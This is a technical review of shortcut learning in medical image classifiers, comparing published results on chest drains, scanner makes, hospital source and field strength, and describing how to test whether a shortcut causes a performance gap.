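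The published results allow a check for field strength, but only after correcting a table that seems to be mislabelled. Besides accuracy, it lists positive predictive value (PPV, the share of the network's positive calls that are right) and negative predictive value (NPV, the same for negative calls). In every test row, these two figures average to the accuracy, within rounding. Sensitivity and specificity always average to the accuracy when half the test images contain a tumour. Predictive values would do so only if every network called half the images positive. In that case, the alignment row, with 0.04 and 1.00, would mean that only 2% of the test images contain a tumour, while the baseline rows would give 38% to 52%. All the networks had the same test images, so the columns must be sensitivity and specificity, or something very close to them.

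The field-strength row has 0.62 and 0.41. Since ResNet-50 classified all 1.5-tesla images as positive, about 62% of the tumour images and 59% of the tumour-free images must have come from 1.5-tesla scanners. Field strength was therefore almost independent of the label in the test set, as the experiment requires.

The alignment row is less reassuring, because a sensitivity of 0.04 and a specificity of 1.00 mean that the network called nearly every test image tumour-free. If it was judging by orientation, nearly all the test images must have faced the same way. The test set is still correlation-free, because a feature with only one value carries no information about the label. But it works like a shortcut-absent set rather than a balanced one, and any network that judged only by orientation would automatically score 50% on it.

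An accuracy of 52% on such a test doesn't show that the network couldn't distinguish tumour images from the others. It may have ranked tumour images higher but still given almost all of them a probability below the threshold. Boland and colleagues' moving-square network behaved this way on X-rays without squares. Won and colleagues could have tested for this by reporting AUROC or by flipping half the test images of each class.

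### The effect of correlation strength

All the correlations in SpurBreast were perfect, so the shortcut held for every training image. Real correlations usually have exceptions, and even a modest number of them can reduce the harm. Boland and colleagues measured the difference in sensitivity between aligned and conflicting cases at four levels of correlation, using networks with no protection against shortcuts. The table gives their results, with the reference model in the first row.

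| Correlation | X-ray: noise | X-ray: fixed square | X-ray: moving square | Skin: noise | Skin: fixed square | Skin: moving square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.409 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| 75% | 0.445 | 0.387 | 0.201 | 0.253 | 0.273 | 0.186 |
| 85% | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.423 | 0.274 | 0.376 | 0.294 |
| 95% | 0.939 | 0.912 | 0.791 | 0.959 | 0.861 | 0.703 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.777 | 0.844 |

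In the X-rays, even at a correlation of 75%, the network missed many more cases without the fixed square than with it. The moving square had about half as much effect at that level, presumably because it is harder to learn, but nearly as much at 100%. In the skin images, the effect of noise rose sharply between 85% and 95%. If these percentages are shares of aligned images, the 1,120-image training set contained 168 conflicting images at 85% and 56 at 95%. The apparent improvement for the fixed square in skin images at 100% may be due to chance, since the standard deviation over five training runs was 0.093.

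These networks also had help that a developer unaware of the shortcut could not have given them. Boland and colleagues balanced the shortcut in the validation set and stopped training when the validation loss stopped improving, which discourages reliance on the shortcut. Won and colleagues, by contrast, chose their networks using a validation set with the full correlation. In a separate experiment with synthetic 3D brain scans, Boland and colleagues gave all the data splits the same correlation. A subtle deformation of the brain accompanied the disease label at a rate of only 65%, yet the network trained on these scans had a significantly larger sensitivity difference than one trained without the deformation.

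One reason 75% was enough in the X-rays may be that pneumothorax was hard for these networks to recognise. The reference model had an AUROC of about 0.75, which corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 69% when the classes are equal and the scores follow two bell curves of the same width. A rule based only on the square would be right 75% of the time, so the shortcut was a better predictor than anything the network could learn about the disease from these images.

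If this is right, networks should resist a shortcut for longer when the disease is easy to recognise. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* gives some evidence for this. Müller and Berens varied the training correlation and measured how much protective methods improved on a standard network in a reversed test. The second column below gives the AUROC of their rebalanced network on the original test set, to indicate how easy the task is, and the third converts it to accuracy in the same rough way.

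| Task and shortcut | AUROC | Approximate accuracy | Correlation at which the methods began to help clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion, patient sex | 0.88 | 80% | 70–85% |
| Handwritten digits, stroke thickness | 0.98 | 93% | Above 85% |
| Drusen, digital filter | 0.99 | 95% | 90–93% |

The order is as expected, but three tasks are too few to establish a rule, and the shortcuts were of different kinds. Once the correlation was strong enough, the methods' benefit grew quickly. For the digits, most methods added about 5 to 10 points of AUROC at a 95% correlation, and the best added 25 to 30 at 98%. For drusen, the gains reached 40 to 50 points at 98%.

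These figures are improvements from protective methods, so they measure the harm only indirectly. An ineffective method would show no improvement even if the standard network relied heavily on the shortcut, so the small gains at moderate correlations don't prove that reliance was small there. Boland and colleagues' sensitivity differences are better evidence on that point.

### Earlier experiments with skewed chest X-rays

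Researchers used this design on chest X-rays several years before SpurBreast. For *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues collected X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure and trained networks to recognise congestive heart failure. In the skewed training sets, heart failure coincided perfectly with one attribute, such as being female or having a pacemaker. The unskewed sets were similar in size but lacked this correlation. The researchers tested all the networks on the same 111 patients. They ran similar experiments on pneumonia with two public collections, MIMIC and CheXpert, using 1,000 test patients from each.

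Skewing the training data by sex lowered performance most consistently. The AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.53 in MIMIC and from 0.82 to 0.63 in CheXpert. For heart failure, the paper's text reports a fall from 0.81 to 0.66, but a table in its appendix lists 0.59 for the network skewed by sex and 0.66 for the one skewed by age, so the figure in the text may be a mistake. The sex-skewed network was trained to diagnose heart failure, but its scores separated women from men with an AUROC of 0.92, which is strong evidence that sex caused the drop.

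Training on data in which pacemakers were correlated with heart failure seemed to do no harm, even though a network could detect a pacemaker with an AUROC of 0.97. The appendix suggests an explanation. The pacemaker-skewed network had an AUROC of only 0.55 for heart failure, so if it is the network in the main comparison, the unskewed one can't have been much better. Each was trained on only about 40 to 50 patients with heart failure. When Jabbour and colleagues first trained a network on other chest X-ray tasks and then adjusted only its last layer on the same skewed data, it reached 0.86. Heart failure could therefore be diagnosed from these images, and the comparison showed no harm because the unskewed network was a poor reference.

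Selecting patients to create a skew also changes who is in the training set. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this in another experiment by using the same training images but blurring them slightly, with a filter whose strength depended on the diagnosis. They used three pairs of strengths, which a network could distinguish with AUROCs of 0.98, 0.85 and 0.73. The corresponding heart failure networks scored 0.53, 0.51 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for a network trained without the skew. Only the first two drops were statistically significant by the paper's test. With the two easier shortcuts, the networks diagnosed heart failure barely better than chance, even though the filters differed only slightly.

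Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, introduced a weaker correlation. They removed X-rays from their training data until 20% of the men's images and 2% of the women's in MIMIC had a pneumonia label, and 10% and 3% in CheXpert. They tested on images from PadChest, selected so that the rate was 5% for both. A standard network had an AUROC of 0.718 when trained without this correlation and 0.640 when trained with it. The MIMIC figures imply that a rule based on gender alone would have had an AUROC of about 0.78 on those training images, so gender was a useful shortcut even though many cases contradicted it.

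The selection changed the PadChest test images as well as the training data, but this apparently didn't make the test harder, because a network trained on PadChest itself scored 0.841 before the selection and 0.840 after it. Without any added correlation, the network trained in the United States scored 0.12 lower than the one trained on PadChest, and the gender correlation increased this gap to 0.20. Zhang and colleagues compared eight methods designed for unfamiliar hospitals, and none consistently prevented such losses.

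### From susceptibility to harm

The Duke scans show that a network can be highly susceptible to a shortcut that does little actual harm. When the researchers tied field strength to the label, relying on it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 25 points. In an ordinary random sample of the same patients, it accompanied 62% of the tumour images and 59% of the others. By the earlier formula for accuracy, removing such a weak association could lower the score by at most 1.5 points, even for a network that used nothing else. Such a network would also score only about 50% on an ordinary Duke test set, so nobody would deploy it.

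The susceptibility would matter if a developer combined Duke's tumour images with tumour-free scans from a screening centre that had only 3-tesla machines. Correlations this strong occur in pooled data. Müller and Berens defend their choice of 95% by citing the COVID-19 collections that DeGrave and colleagues studied. The pneumonia X-rays that Zech and colleagues pooled are another example.

To estimate the harm of a particular model, a hospital needs to test that model and know the correlation in both the model's training data and the hospital's own patients. In these experiments, the experimenters trained new networks on data they had rearranged, and the result can change greatly with the arrangement. For the fixed square in chest X-rays, the sensitivity difference was more than twice as large with a perfect correlation as with a 75% correlation.

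A negative result can be more useful, because a network that ignores a feature that perfectly predicts the training label is unlikely to rely on it when the correlation is weaker. Surgery type in SpurBreast is an example, so a developer with limited time could reasonably check scanner differences first. This holds only if the training set was large enough for the network to learn the feature and the reference model was good enough to reveal a drop in performance, which was doubtful for the pacemakers. In the surgery experiment, ResNet-50 reached a training accuracy of only 0.53, so it may have stopped learning too early to find a subtle shortcut.

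The reference model may also use shortcuts. Boland and colleagues trained their pneumothorax reference on X-rays without added squares or noise, but those X-rays came from CheXpert, where chest drains often accompany the disease. If the reference and the examined network both rely on drains, much of the resulting harm cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The shortfall then measures the harm from the added square but little of the harm from the drains.

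## Gaps measured on shortcuts that occur in hospital data

Researchers have also measured the effects of shortcuts already present in the data, mainly chest drains, scanners and hospitals. These results are closer to clinical practice than those with artificial squares, but they are harder to interpret because patients with and without a drain also differ in other ways, and few of the studies have a reference model.

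### Chest drains

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known result, from a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays. The network had an overall AUROC of 0.87 for pneumothorax. A radiologist reviewed its errors and found that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled each pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The network's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

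About 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, so the overall score mostly measured how well the network recognised patients whom doctors had already treated. A pneumothorax is usually harmless once treated but can kill if left untreated.

Positive predictive value was 0.90 for cases with drains and 0.60 for those without. If both values are calculated with the same false positives, part of this gap arises because cases without drains were rarer, which lowers their value even when the network is equally sensitive to both groups. There were four cases with drains for every one without, so equal sensitivity would give a value of about 0.69 for cases without drains. The further drop to 0.60 implies that the network was about 1.5 times as sensitive to cases with drains.

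The three AUROCs are not quite consistent. If the researchers compared both groups with the same pneumothorax-free patients, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. An overall AUROC of 0.87 would require only about 59% of the cases to have drains. The AUROCs probably come from slightly different sets of images, so the difference of 0.17 is best read as approximate.

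### Why the difference between the groups is not the gap

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* repeated the comparison with new networks and a cleaner test. The researchers trained the networks on CheXpert images, half of them with a pneumothorax, and tested them on both CheXpert and NIH images. Each test set had 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 without. None of the images without a pneumothorax showed a drain, and the researchers varied only the share of pneumothorax images that showed one.

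| Training images | Test images from | All with drains | Half with drains | None with drains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | CheXpert | 0.802 | 0.743 | 0.698 |
| 24,000 | CheXpert | 0.847 | 0.810 | 0.767 |
| 4,000 | NIH | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.582 |
| 24,000 | NIH | 0.811 | 0.744 | 0.655 |

The last column reports the result of a shortcut-absent test. In the "all with drains" column, a drain identifies every pneumothorax, so the score is higher than on an ordinary test set, which also contains some untreated patients. The generalisation gap is therefore smaller than the difference between these two columns.

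The size of the gap depends on how common drains are. Let s be the share of pneumothorax patients with a drain in the ordinary test set. If nobody else has one,

gap = s × (score with drains − score without drains).

For the larger CheXpert training set, the difference is 0.080. If half the pneumothorax patients had drains, the gap would be 0.040, close to the 0.043 in the table. The two figures differ because the test sets contain different patients. If 80% had drains, as in the test set that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used, the gap would be 0.064.

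Untreated cases may also be harder to see, so even a network that ignored drains might miss more of them. Treated cases could instead be the harder ones, because a drain may already have re-expanded the lung and left little air to detect. The study had no reference model trained without the correlation, so it can't show how much of the 0.080 gap comes from reliance on drains.

The test also leaves out patients who have drains but no pneumothorax, although the hand-labelled CheXpert sample described earlier contained many. A network could wrongly detect pneumothorax in all of them without lowering any of its scores in the table.

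Training on six times as many images improved every score, but the measured difference fell only slightly, from 0.104 to 0.080 on CheXpert and from 0.171 to 0.156 on NIH. With only 600 test images, the margin of error for a single score is about 0.04, which is too large to tell whether the true difference shrank.

In the external test, when the networks trained on 24,000 images were tested on NIH patients instead of CheXpert patients, their score fell by 0.036 for pneumothoraces with drains and by 0.112 for those without. A drain looks much the same in any hospital, so a network that relies on drains can keep most of its performance on treated patients. A hospital that tested such a network on its own X-rays, most of them from treated patients, would see a modest drop and could easily miss the much larger drop for untreated patients.

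### Drains and vision-language models

Recent work has moved from networks trained on disease labels to vision-language models, which learn by matching images with text. Sourget and colleagues tested six models that follow the CLIP design, in which one network encodes the X-ray, another encodes the radiology report, and training makes the encodings of matching pairs similar. Without training the models further, they compared each X-ray with the phrases "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings" and converted the two similarities into a probability.

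They report the drain results mainly as adjusted AUPRC. The AUPRC is the area under a curve of precision against sensitivity, and a model that guesses at random scores about the prevalence of the disease. Pneumothorax was probably about twice as common in the images with drains, since later counts for the same test set give 13.9% and 7.3%. The adjustment is

1 − log(AUPRC) / log(prevalence),

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. With a prevalence of 10%, for example, an AUPRC of 0.32 becomes 0.5.

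Five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on images with drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUROC of only 0.45 for pneumothorax on a different collection, MIMIC, so its performance had little room to fall. The adjustment fixes the two ends of the scale, but scores in between are not fully comparable when prevalence differs, so the measure itself may account for some of the difference.

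Even so, the pattern appears in models that learned from reports. Reports that mention a pneumothorax may often mention the drain too, so matching text with images links the two. The models might also do better simply because treated pneumothoraces are larger. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

In August 2026, Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller difference. They froze the image network of MedCLIP, one of the six models, and trained a simple classifier on its final features to recognise pneumothorax in NIH X-rays. The AUROC was 0.840 on images with drains, 0.812 on those without, and 0.839 overall.

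Their design explains part of the contrast with the earlier studies. They apparently also split the patients without a pneumothorax by whether they had a drain, since the overall score would have been 0.830 if both groups had shared the same pneumothorax-free patients. Each score therefore measures how well the network ranks patients who either all have drains or all lack them, so detecting a drain cannot improve either score. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, a network could raise its score on the "all with drains" test just by detecting drains.

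This makes 0.812 a shortcut-absent score, and the gap is 0.839 − 0.812 = 0.027. The paper doesn't give a balanced score, but the pair weights introduced earlier limit how low it could be. To produce the overall score of 0.839, the classifier must have correctly ordered about 85% of the pairs that differed in drain status. In the worst case, it always ranked a treated pneumothorax above a pneumothorax-free patient without a drain, but ranked an untreated pneumothorax above a pneumothorax-free patient with a drain only 54% of the time. Its balanced AUROC would then be about 0.80, so the gap can't be much more than 0.04.

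This study is only weak evidence that MedCLIP resists the shortcut, because the automatic drain labels on the pneumothorax-free images contain errors that could hide much of the effect.

In a more encouraging earlier study, Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues tested a network trained to recognise a wide range of findings on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous form. In every subgroup they examined, its performance was statistically no worse than on the whole test set, with 0.05 as the smallest AUROC difference they considered clinically important. Large subgroup differences are therefore avoidable, though the study doesn't establish which part of the training prevented them.

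### Two makes of X-ray machine

The PadChest results from Pedersen and colleagues show a clearer sign of a shortcut. As an earlier table showed, cardiomegaly is about equally common in images from PadChest's two makes of machine, while pneumothorax is far more common in images from the Philips machines. Pedersen and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each disease and reported its AUROC on all test images and on the images from each make alone.

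| Disease | All images | Philips only | Imaging Dynamics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.905 | 0.893 | 0.917 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.852 |

The overall score lies between the other two for cardiomegaly but is higher than both for pneumothorax. The pneumothorax result can happen only if the classifier ranks patients from different machines more accurately than patients from the same machine, as expected if it used the machine as a clue.

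The image counts explain the size of the effect. In the test set, 78 of the 82 pneumothorax images came from Philips machines, while the images without a pneumothorax were split almost evenly between the two makes. Nearly half of all pairs therefore match a Philips pneumothorax image with a pneumothorax-free image from the other make. To reach 0.875 overall, the classifier must have ordered between 94% and 99% of those pairs correctly. It ordered 80% correctly when both images came from Philips machines.

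The same 78 pneumothorax images appear in both kinds of pair, so unusually easy pneumothorax cases can't explain the difference, but differences among the pneumothorax-free patients might. For example, if those imaged on Philips machines were sicker, their images would be harder to tell from images showing a pneumothorax. Even so, the Philips-only score is more useful for a hospital with a single make of machine, and it is 0.074 lower than the published overall score. The Imaging Dynamics score is based on four pneumothorax images, so it means very little.

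### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues has the same structure, with hospitals in place of machines. As described earlier, their network reached an AUC of 0.931 on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH but scored much lower within each hospital. They also trained networks on each hospital's X-rays separately and tested all the networks on 3,807 X-rays from a third system, at Indiana University.

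| Training data | Pooled test | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The pooled network's score fell from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 at Indiana, an unfamiliar hospital. This drop, the one usually quoted, has less to do with Indiana than with the loss of the comparison between hospitals, which had made the pooled test easy. When the test covered one hospital at a time, the network scored no better on new patients from the two familiar hospitals than it did at Indiana.

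The single-hospital networks can serve as rough reference models, because the hospital could not have been a shortcut in their training. At Mount Sinai, the pooled network scored 0.805 and the single-hospital network 0.802. At the NIH, the pooled network scored 0.017 lower than the single-hospital one, which is within the margin of error. The shortfall is thus close to zero, while the gap is large, between 0.126 and 0.198. The hospital shortcut seems to have inflated the pooled score without making the network noticeably worse at recognising pneumonia within a hospital.

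These references are imperfect because each was trained on fewer images than the pooled network and could have used shortcuts within its own hospital, such as the difference between the machines on the wards and in the emergency department at Mount Sinai.

Recognising the hospital may not explain all of the pooled network's advantage. The network trained only at Mount Sinai had never seen an NIH image, so it could not have learned that pneumonia was rarer there. By the same pair weights, it must still have ordered about 89% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly, compared with about 98% for the pooled network. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and these patients may have looked sicker on their X-rays.

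Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately for each test so that the network caught 95% of pneumonia cases. The network correctly cleared 71% of patients without pneumonia on the pooled test, but only 45% at Mount Sinai alone and 23% at the NIH and Indiana. Someone who bought the network based on the pooled result would expect about 29 false alarms per 100 patients without pneumonia and could get 77.

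To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

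This time the network trained on unequal rates also scored 0.091 lower in Indiana than the one trained on equal rates. That suggests real harm, unlike the near-zero shortfall above. One possible reason is that these training sets contained far fewer pneumonia cases than the full pool, so the networks had less opportunity to learn the disease alongside the shortcut. The estimate is also imprecise, because the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.645 to 0.819 for the network trained on equal rates and 0.552 to 0.730 for the one trained on unequal rates.

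The Indiana data also differ from the other two hospitals' data in ways that can raise or lower an external score, so testing on them does not isolate the effect of the hospital shortcut. Indiana's patients were all outpatients. Curators labelled its images by hand from the radiology reports, while software labelled the images from the other two hospitals. The Mount Sinai software counted a case as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

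### COVID-19 detectors and external data with the same shortcuts

An external test can also fail to remove the shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues built two datasets to study this. Dataset I combined 408 COVID-19 images, most from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with negative cases from the NIH collection. Dataset II combined 1,596 COVID-19 images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain with negative cases from PadChest, which comes from a single hospital in the same region.

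The networks trained on Dataset I did very well on held-out images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II, the Spanish data, also scored high internally and low on Dataset I. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to be less prone to shortcuts, because both classes came from one region and one research team published both collections. But the images came from different hospitals and years, which was apparently enough to introduce shortcuts.

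Tests did not support two other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks, which have less capacity to pick up subtle patterns, generalised no better. The two datasets might also have defined the disease differently. Images published in papers tend to show obvious COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with clear lungs. Counting only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not remove the gap.

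Some of the remaining performance on the external data also came from shortcuts. In both datasets, the positive and negative images came from separate collections, so testing on one a detector trained on the other doesn't remove all the spurious correlations. For example, the patient's position in the image differed between the classes in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these networks worked well on the other dataset. A COVID-19 detector could therefore use either feature in both datasets.

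Half the performance disappeared, and some of the rest probably came from shared shortcuts, so the researchers concluded that only a minority of the performance reflected signs of COVID-19. The drop is therefore a lower bound on how much the detectors relied on shortcuts. Few patients were probably affected. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where he worked, that such models were probably rarely or never used clinically. At least one of them, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research.

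In another external comparison, Sourget and colleagues took the networks they had trained on PadChest X-rays with the lungs blacked out and tested them on the NIH collection. If those networks had been using clues peculiar to the Spanish hospital, they should fail elsewhere, and they mostly did. For pleural effusion, the network trained without the rectangle around the lungs scored at least 0.85 on PadChest but 0.58 on the NIH images. For pneumonia, the score fell from at least 0.74 to 0.52.

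But the external images were complete X-rays with the lungs visible, so the test changed both the kind of image and the hospital. Networks trained on complete X-rays allow a fairer comparison, and they also did poorly, with external AUROCs of 0.72 for effusion, 0.62 for pneumonia and 0.56 for pneumothorax. Those scores reflect every difference between the two collections, including differences in labeling.

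### Hospital signals in current models

*What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur, 2026) suggests that newer training methods have not removed hospital signals from models' internal features. The study covered both ordinary image classifiers and models that match X-rays with reports. The classifiers, trained on NIH labels, scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on CheXpert. Networks pretrained on unlabelled chest X-rays did better than those pretrained on everyday photographs.

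An external score of 0.88 is weak evidence about shortcuts by itself. The main results don't include a matching score on held-out NIH images, so readers can't calculate a gap. CheXpert also contains many of the same devices as the NIH collection. The researchers kept no record of repeated runs and don't claim that the differences between their networks are significant.

Their test of matching X-rays with reports shows how a change in the test set can hide a drop in performance. The model ranked the correct report in its top ten for 0.24% of X-rays in PadChest, which supplied its training data, and 0.20% in OpenI, an external collection. These rates look almost the same, but the model had 15,000 entries to rank in PadChest and only 6,800 in OpenI. It therefore did 3.6 times as well as chance on PadChest and 1.4 times as well on OpenI. Both rates are low partly because different X-rays can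 have equivalent reports, and only the exact match counted as correct.

Bouaziz and colleagues also checked whether the source of an image could be identified from its OpenI features. OpenI doesn't record the hospital, so they used the names of the image folders as a substitute. A simple classifier could recover these names from the features. That doesn't prove that the models used the information in a diagnosis, but the method that hid the source most effectively also reduced performance on the medical task the most.

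Pathology has a similar problem, because laboratories differ in how they stain and scan tissue. Suppose one cancer centre sends most of the aggressive tumours in a collection. With a random split, a network can learn to recognise that centre's staining and use it to predict aggressive disease in the test slides. Site-preserving validation prevents this by putting all of a centre's slides in either the training set or the test set.

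Site-preserving validation gives an external score for each group of centres in turn. This score excludes any benefit from what the network learned about particular centres, but still includes the benefit of shortcuts that several centres share, such as pen marks around tumours. It may also fall because the new centre's slides look unfamiliar, even if staining had no association with the diagnosis. To measure the effect of the correlation, a tester would also need to compare slides with different diagnoses within the same centre, as in the hospital-by-hospital scores for pneumonia.

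### The score pairs compared

Scores in the table are AUROCs unless labeled otherwise. The last column gives our assessment of whether the second score comes from a test without the spurious correlation and whether the first is an ordinary score to compare it with.

| Shortcut and study | Test design | Score pair | True correlation-free comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | Pneumothorax with a drain or without | 0.94 and 0.77 | No. The groups may differ in difficulty, and the first score covers only treated cases. |
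| Drain, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* | Half of pneumothorax images with drains, or none | 0.810 and 0.767 | Partly. The second set is shortcut-absent, but the researchers chose the share of drains in the first. |
| Drain, Sourget and colleagues | Images with drains or without, six CLIP models | Adjusted AUPRC 0.09 to 0.30 higher with drains in five models | No. Neither group is an ordinary test set. |
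| Drain, Pedersen and colleagues | All images, or only those without drains | 0.839 and 0.812 | Yes in design, but the drain labels are unreliable. |
| Scanner, Pedersen and colleagues | Pneumothorax on both makes, or on Philips only | 0.875 and 0.801 | Yes, for the make of machine. Patients may differ between makes. |
| Hospital, Zech and colleagues | Pooled test, or each hospital alone | 0.931, and 0.805 or 0.733 | Yes, for the hospital. Shortcuts within each hospital remain. |
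| Hospital, Zech and colleagues | Pooled test, or Indiana | 0.931 and 0.815 | Partly. Indiana is a single source, but its patients and labels differ. |
| Image source, DeGrave and colleagues | Internal test, or the other dataset | Half of performance lost | No. The external data share some of the shortcuts. |
| Areas outside the lungs, Sourget and colleagues | Effusion in PadChest without lungs, or in complete NIH images | At least 0.85, and 0.58 | No. The hospital and the type of image both change. |
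| Unspecified, Bouaziz and colleagues | NIH training, CheXpert test | External score only, 0.82 to 0.88 | No. There is no internal score to compare. |

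## Testing whether the shortcut caused the gap

A model's score can fall on a correlation-free test set for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, and it can hold steady even when the model relies heavily on the shortcut. To test whether a particular shortcut is at fault, a tester can compare the model with a reference model on the same images, compare patients with equally severe disease, change only the correlation, and edit the shortcut in or out of individual images. It makes sense to run these checks in this order because the early ones take less work and can make the later ones unnecessary.

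### Drops without a shortcut

The patients in the second test set may be harder to diagnose. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* evaluated a program on chest X-rays of patients lying on their backs. The program's sensitivity was good when the widest space between lung and chest wall exceeded 35 millimetres, but limited when the space was smaller. It also did better when the air lay in the upper part of the chest.

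A difference in severity between treated and untreated cases can produce the same gap in sensitivity as reliance on drains. Suppose a model ignores drains and detects 95% of large pneumothoraces and 60% of small ones. If 80% of treated cases are large but only 30% of untreated cases are, its sensitivity is 88% for treated cases and 70.5% for untreated ones.

Differences in labeling can also cause a drop in score, for example if one hospital counts a positive laboratory test as disease and another requires visible signs. Image quality can lower scores too, as it did in the experiment by Boland and colleagues, where added noise lowered even the reference model's score.

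### Reliance without a drop

The opposite error occurs when the new test set contains the same correlation as the training data, as DeGrave and colleagues found with external COVID-19 images, or when two shortcuts offset each other.

A model might multiply the predicted odds of pneumothorax by four when it detects a drain and divide them by four when it detects a bedside X-ray. At a hospital where every patient with a drain has a bedside X-ray and nobody else does, the two effects cancel, so balancing the test set for drains does not change the model's score. If the hospital starts taking upright X-rays of patients with drains, the model's reliance on drains will quadruple the predicted odds for those patients.

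Opposing shortcuts are easy to create in training. In one experiment, Boland and colleagues deliberately paired one artificial feature with the diseased images and another with the healthy ones. A tester who suspects such a pair needs to vary each feature while holding the other fixed.

### Comparing with a reference model

If the reference model's score falls as much as the examined model's on the same images, the images are probably harder or of lower quality, and the drop is not evidence that the examined model relies on the shortcut. If only the examined model's score falls, image difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

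This comparison matters most in external tests. Sourget and colleagues trained some networks on Spanish X-rays with the lungs blacked out and others on the lungs alone, and both kinds did poorly on NIH images. For pleural effusion, the lungs-only networks had an AUROC of 0.53 and the networks trained without the lungs had 0.63, although both had scored at least 0.85 on Spanish images masked in the same way as their training images. The NIH images were unmasked and therefore unfamiliar to both, which may account for much of the drop. A tester who used the size of the drop to measure reliance on clues outside the lungs would have wrongly concluded that the lungs-only networks relied on them more.

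Human readers can also show whether a task is feasible. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022) tested a public version of CheXNet, a network trained on the NIH collection, on 563 upright X-rays from an emergency unit in Munich. None of the images used for the pneumothorax comparison showed tubes or other foreign material. CheXNet's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.719, compared with 0.889 in its original publication. The combined ratings of three radiology residents reached 0.964, and those of three residents from other specialties reached 0.837.

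The pneumothoraces were therefore visible, so hard-to-read images can't explain the whole drop. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because senior radiologists set the correct answers by looking at the same X-rays.

### Comparing equally severe cases

Rudolph and colleagues also had 6,258 X-rays of patients lying down, labeled for chest tubes and the size of any pneumothorax. They compared patients who had an untreated pneumothorax with patients who had a tube but no pneumothorax. A model that relies on tubes will tend to wrongly rank the patients with tubes higher.

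| Widest gap between lung and chest wall | Pneumothorax patients with a tube | AUROC, untreated pneumothorax against tube without pneumothorax | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 72% | 0.593 | 0.542–0.644 |
| 1–2 cm | 76% | 0.483 | 0.418–0.548 |
| Over 2 cm | 72% | 0.550 | 0.495–0.605 |

When the patients with a pneumothorax had tubes and those without one did not, CheXNet's AUROC was between 0.801 and 0.875, depending on pneumothorax size. It was close to chance on untreated cases even when the pneumothorax was large, so small size alone does not explain why untreated cases were hard. Tubes were about equally common at every size, so severity could hardly have explained a difference between treated and untreated patients in this hospital.

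These pairs are the least favourable possible and make up under 4% of all pairs for large pneumothoraces, where CheXNet's overall AUROC was still 0.818. Stratifying by size also leaves differences among the patients without a pneumothorax. Those with tubes may have scars, fluid or other traces of recent treatment that resemble disease.

### Changing only the correlation

A tester who can retrain the model can vary the correlation in the training data and keep the test images fixed. If the shortcut caused the gap, the gap should grow as the correlation gets stronger. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) trained networks on sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images contained a suspected shortcut. The 50% set was balanced, so the network trained on it can serve as a reference.

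| Disease and suspected shortcut | Diseased training images with shortcut | AUROC with training correlation | AUROC on balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 |
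| | 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| | 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 |

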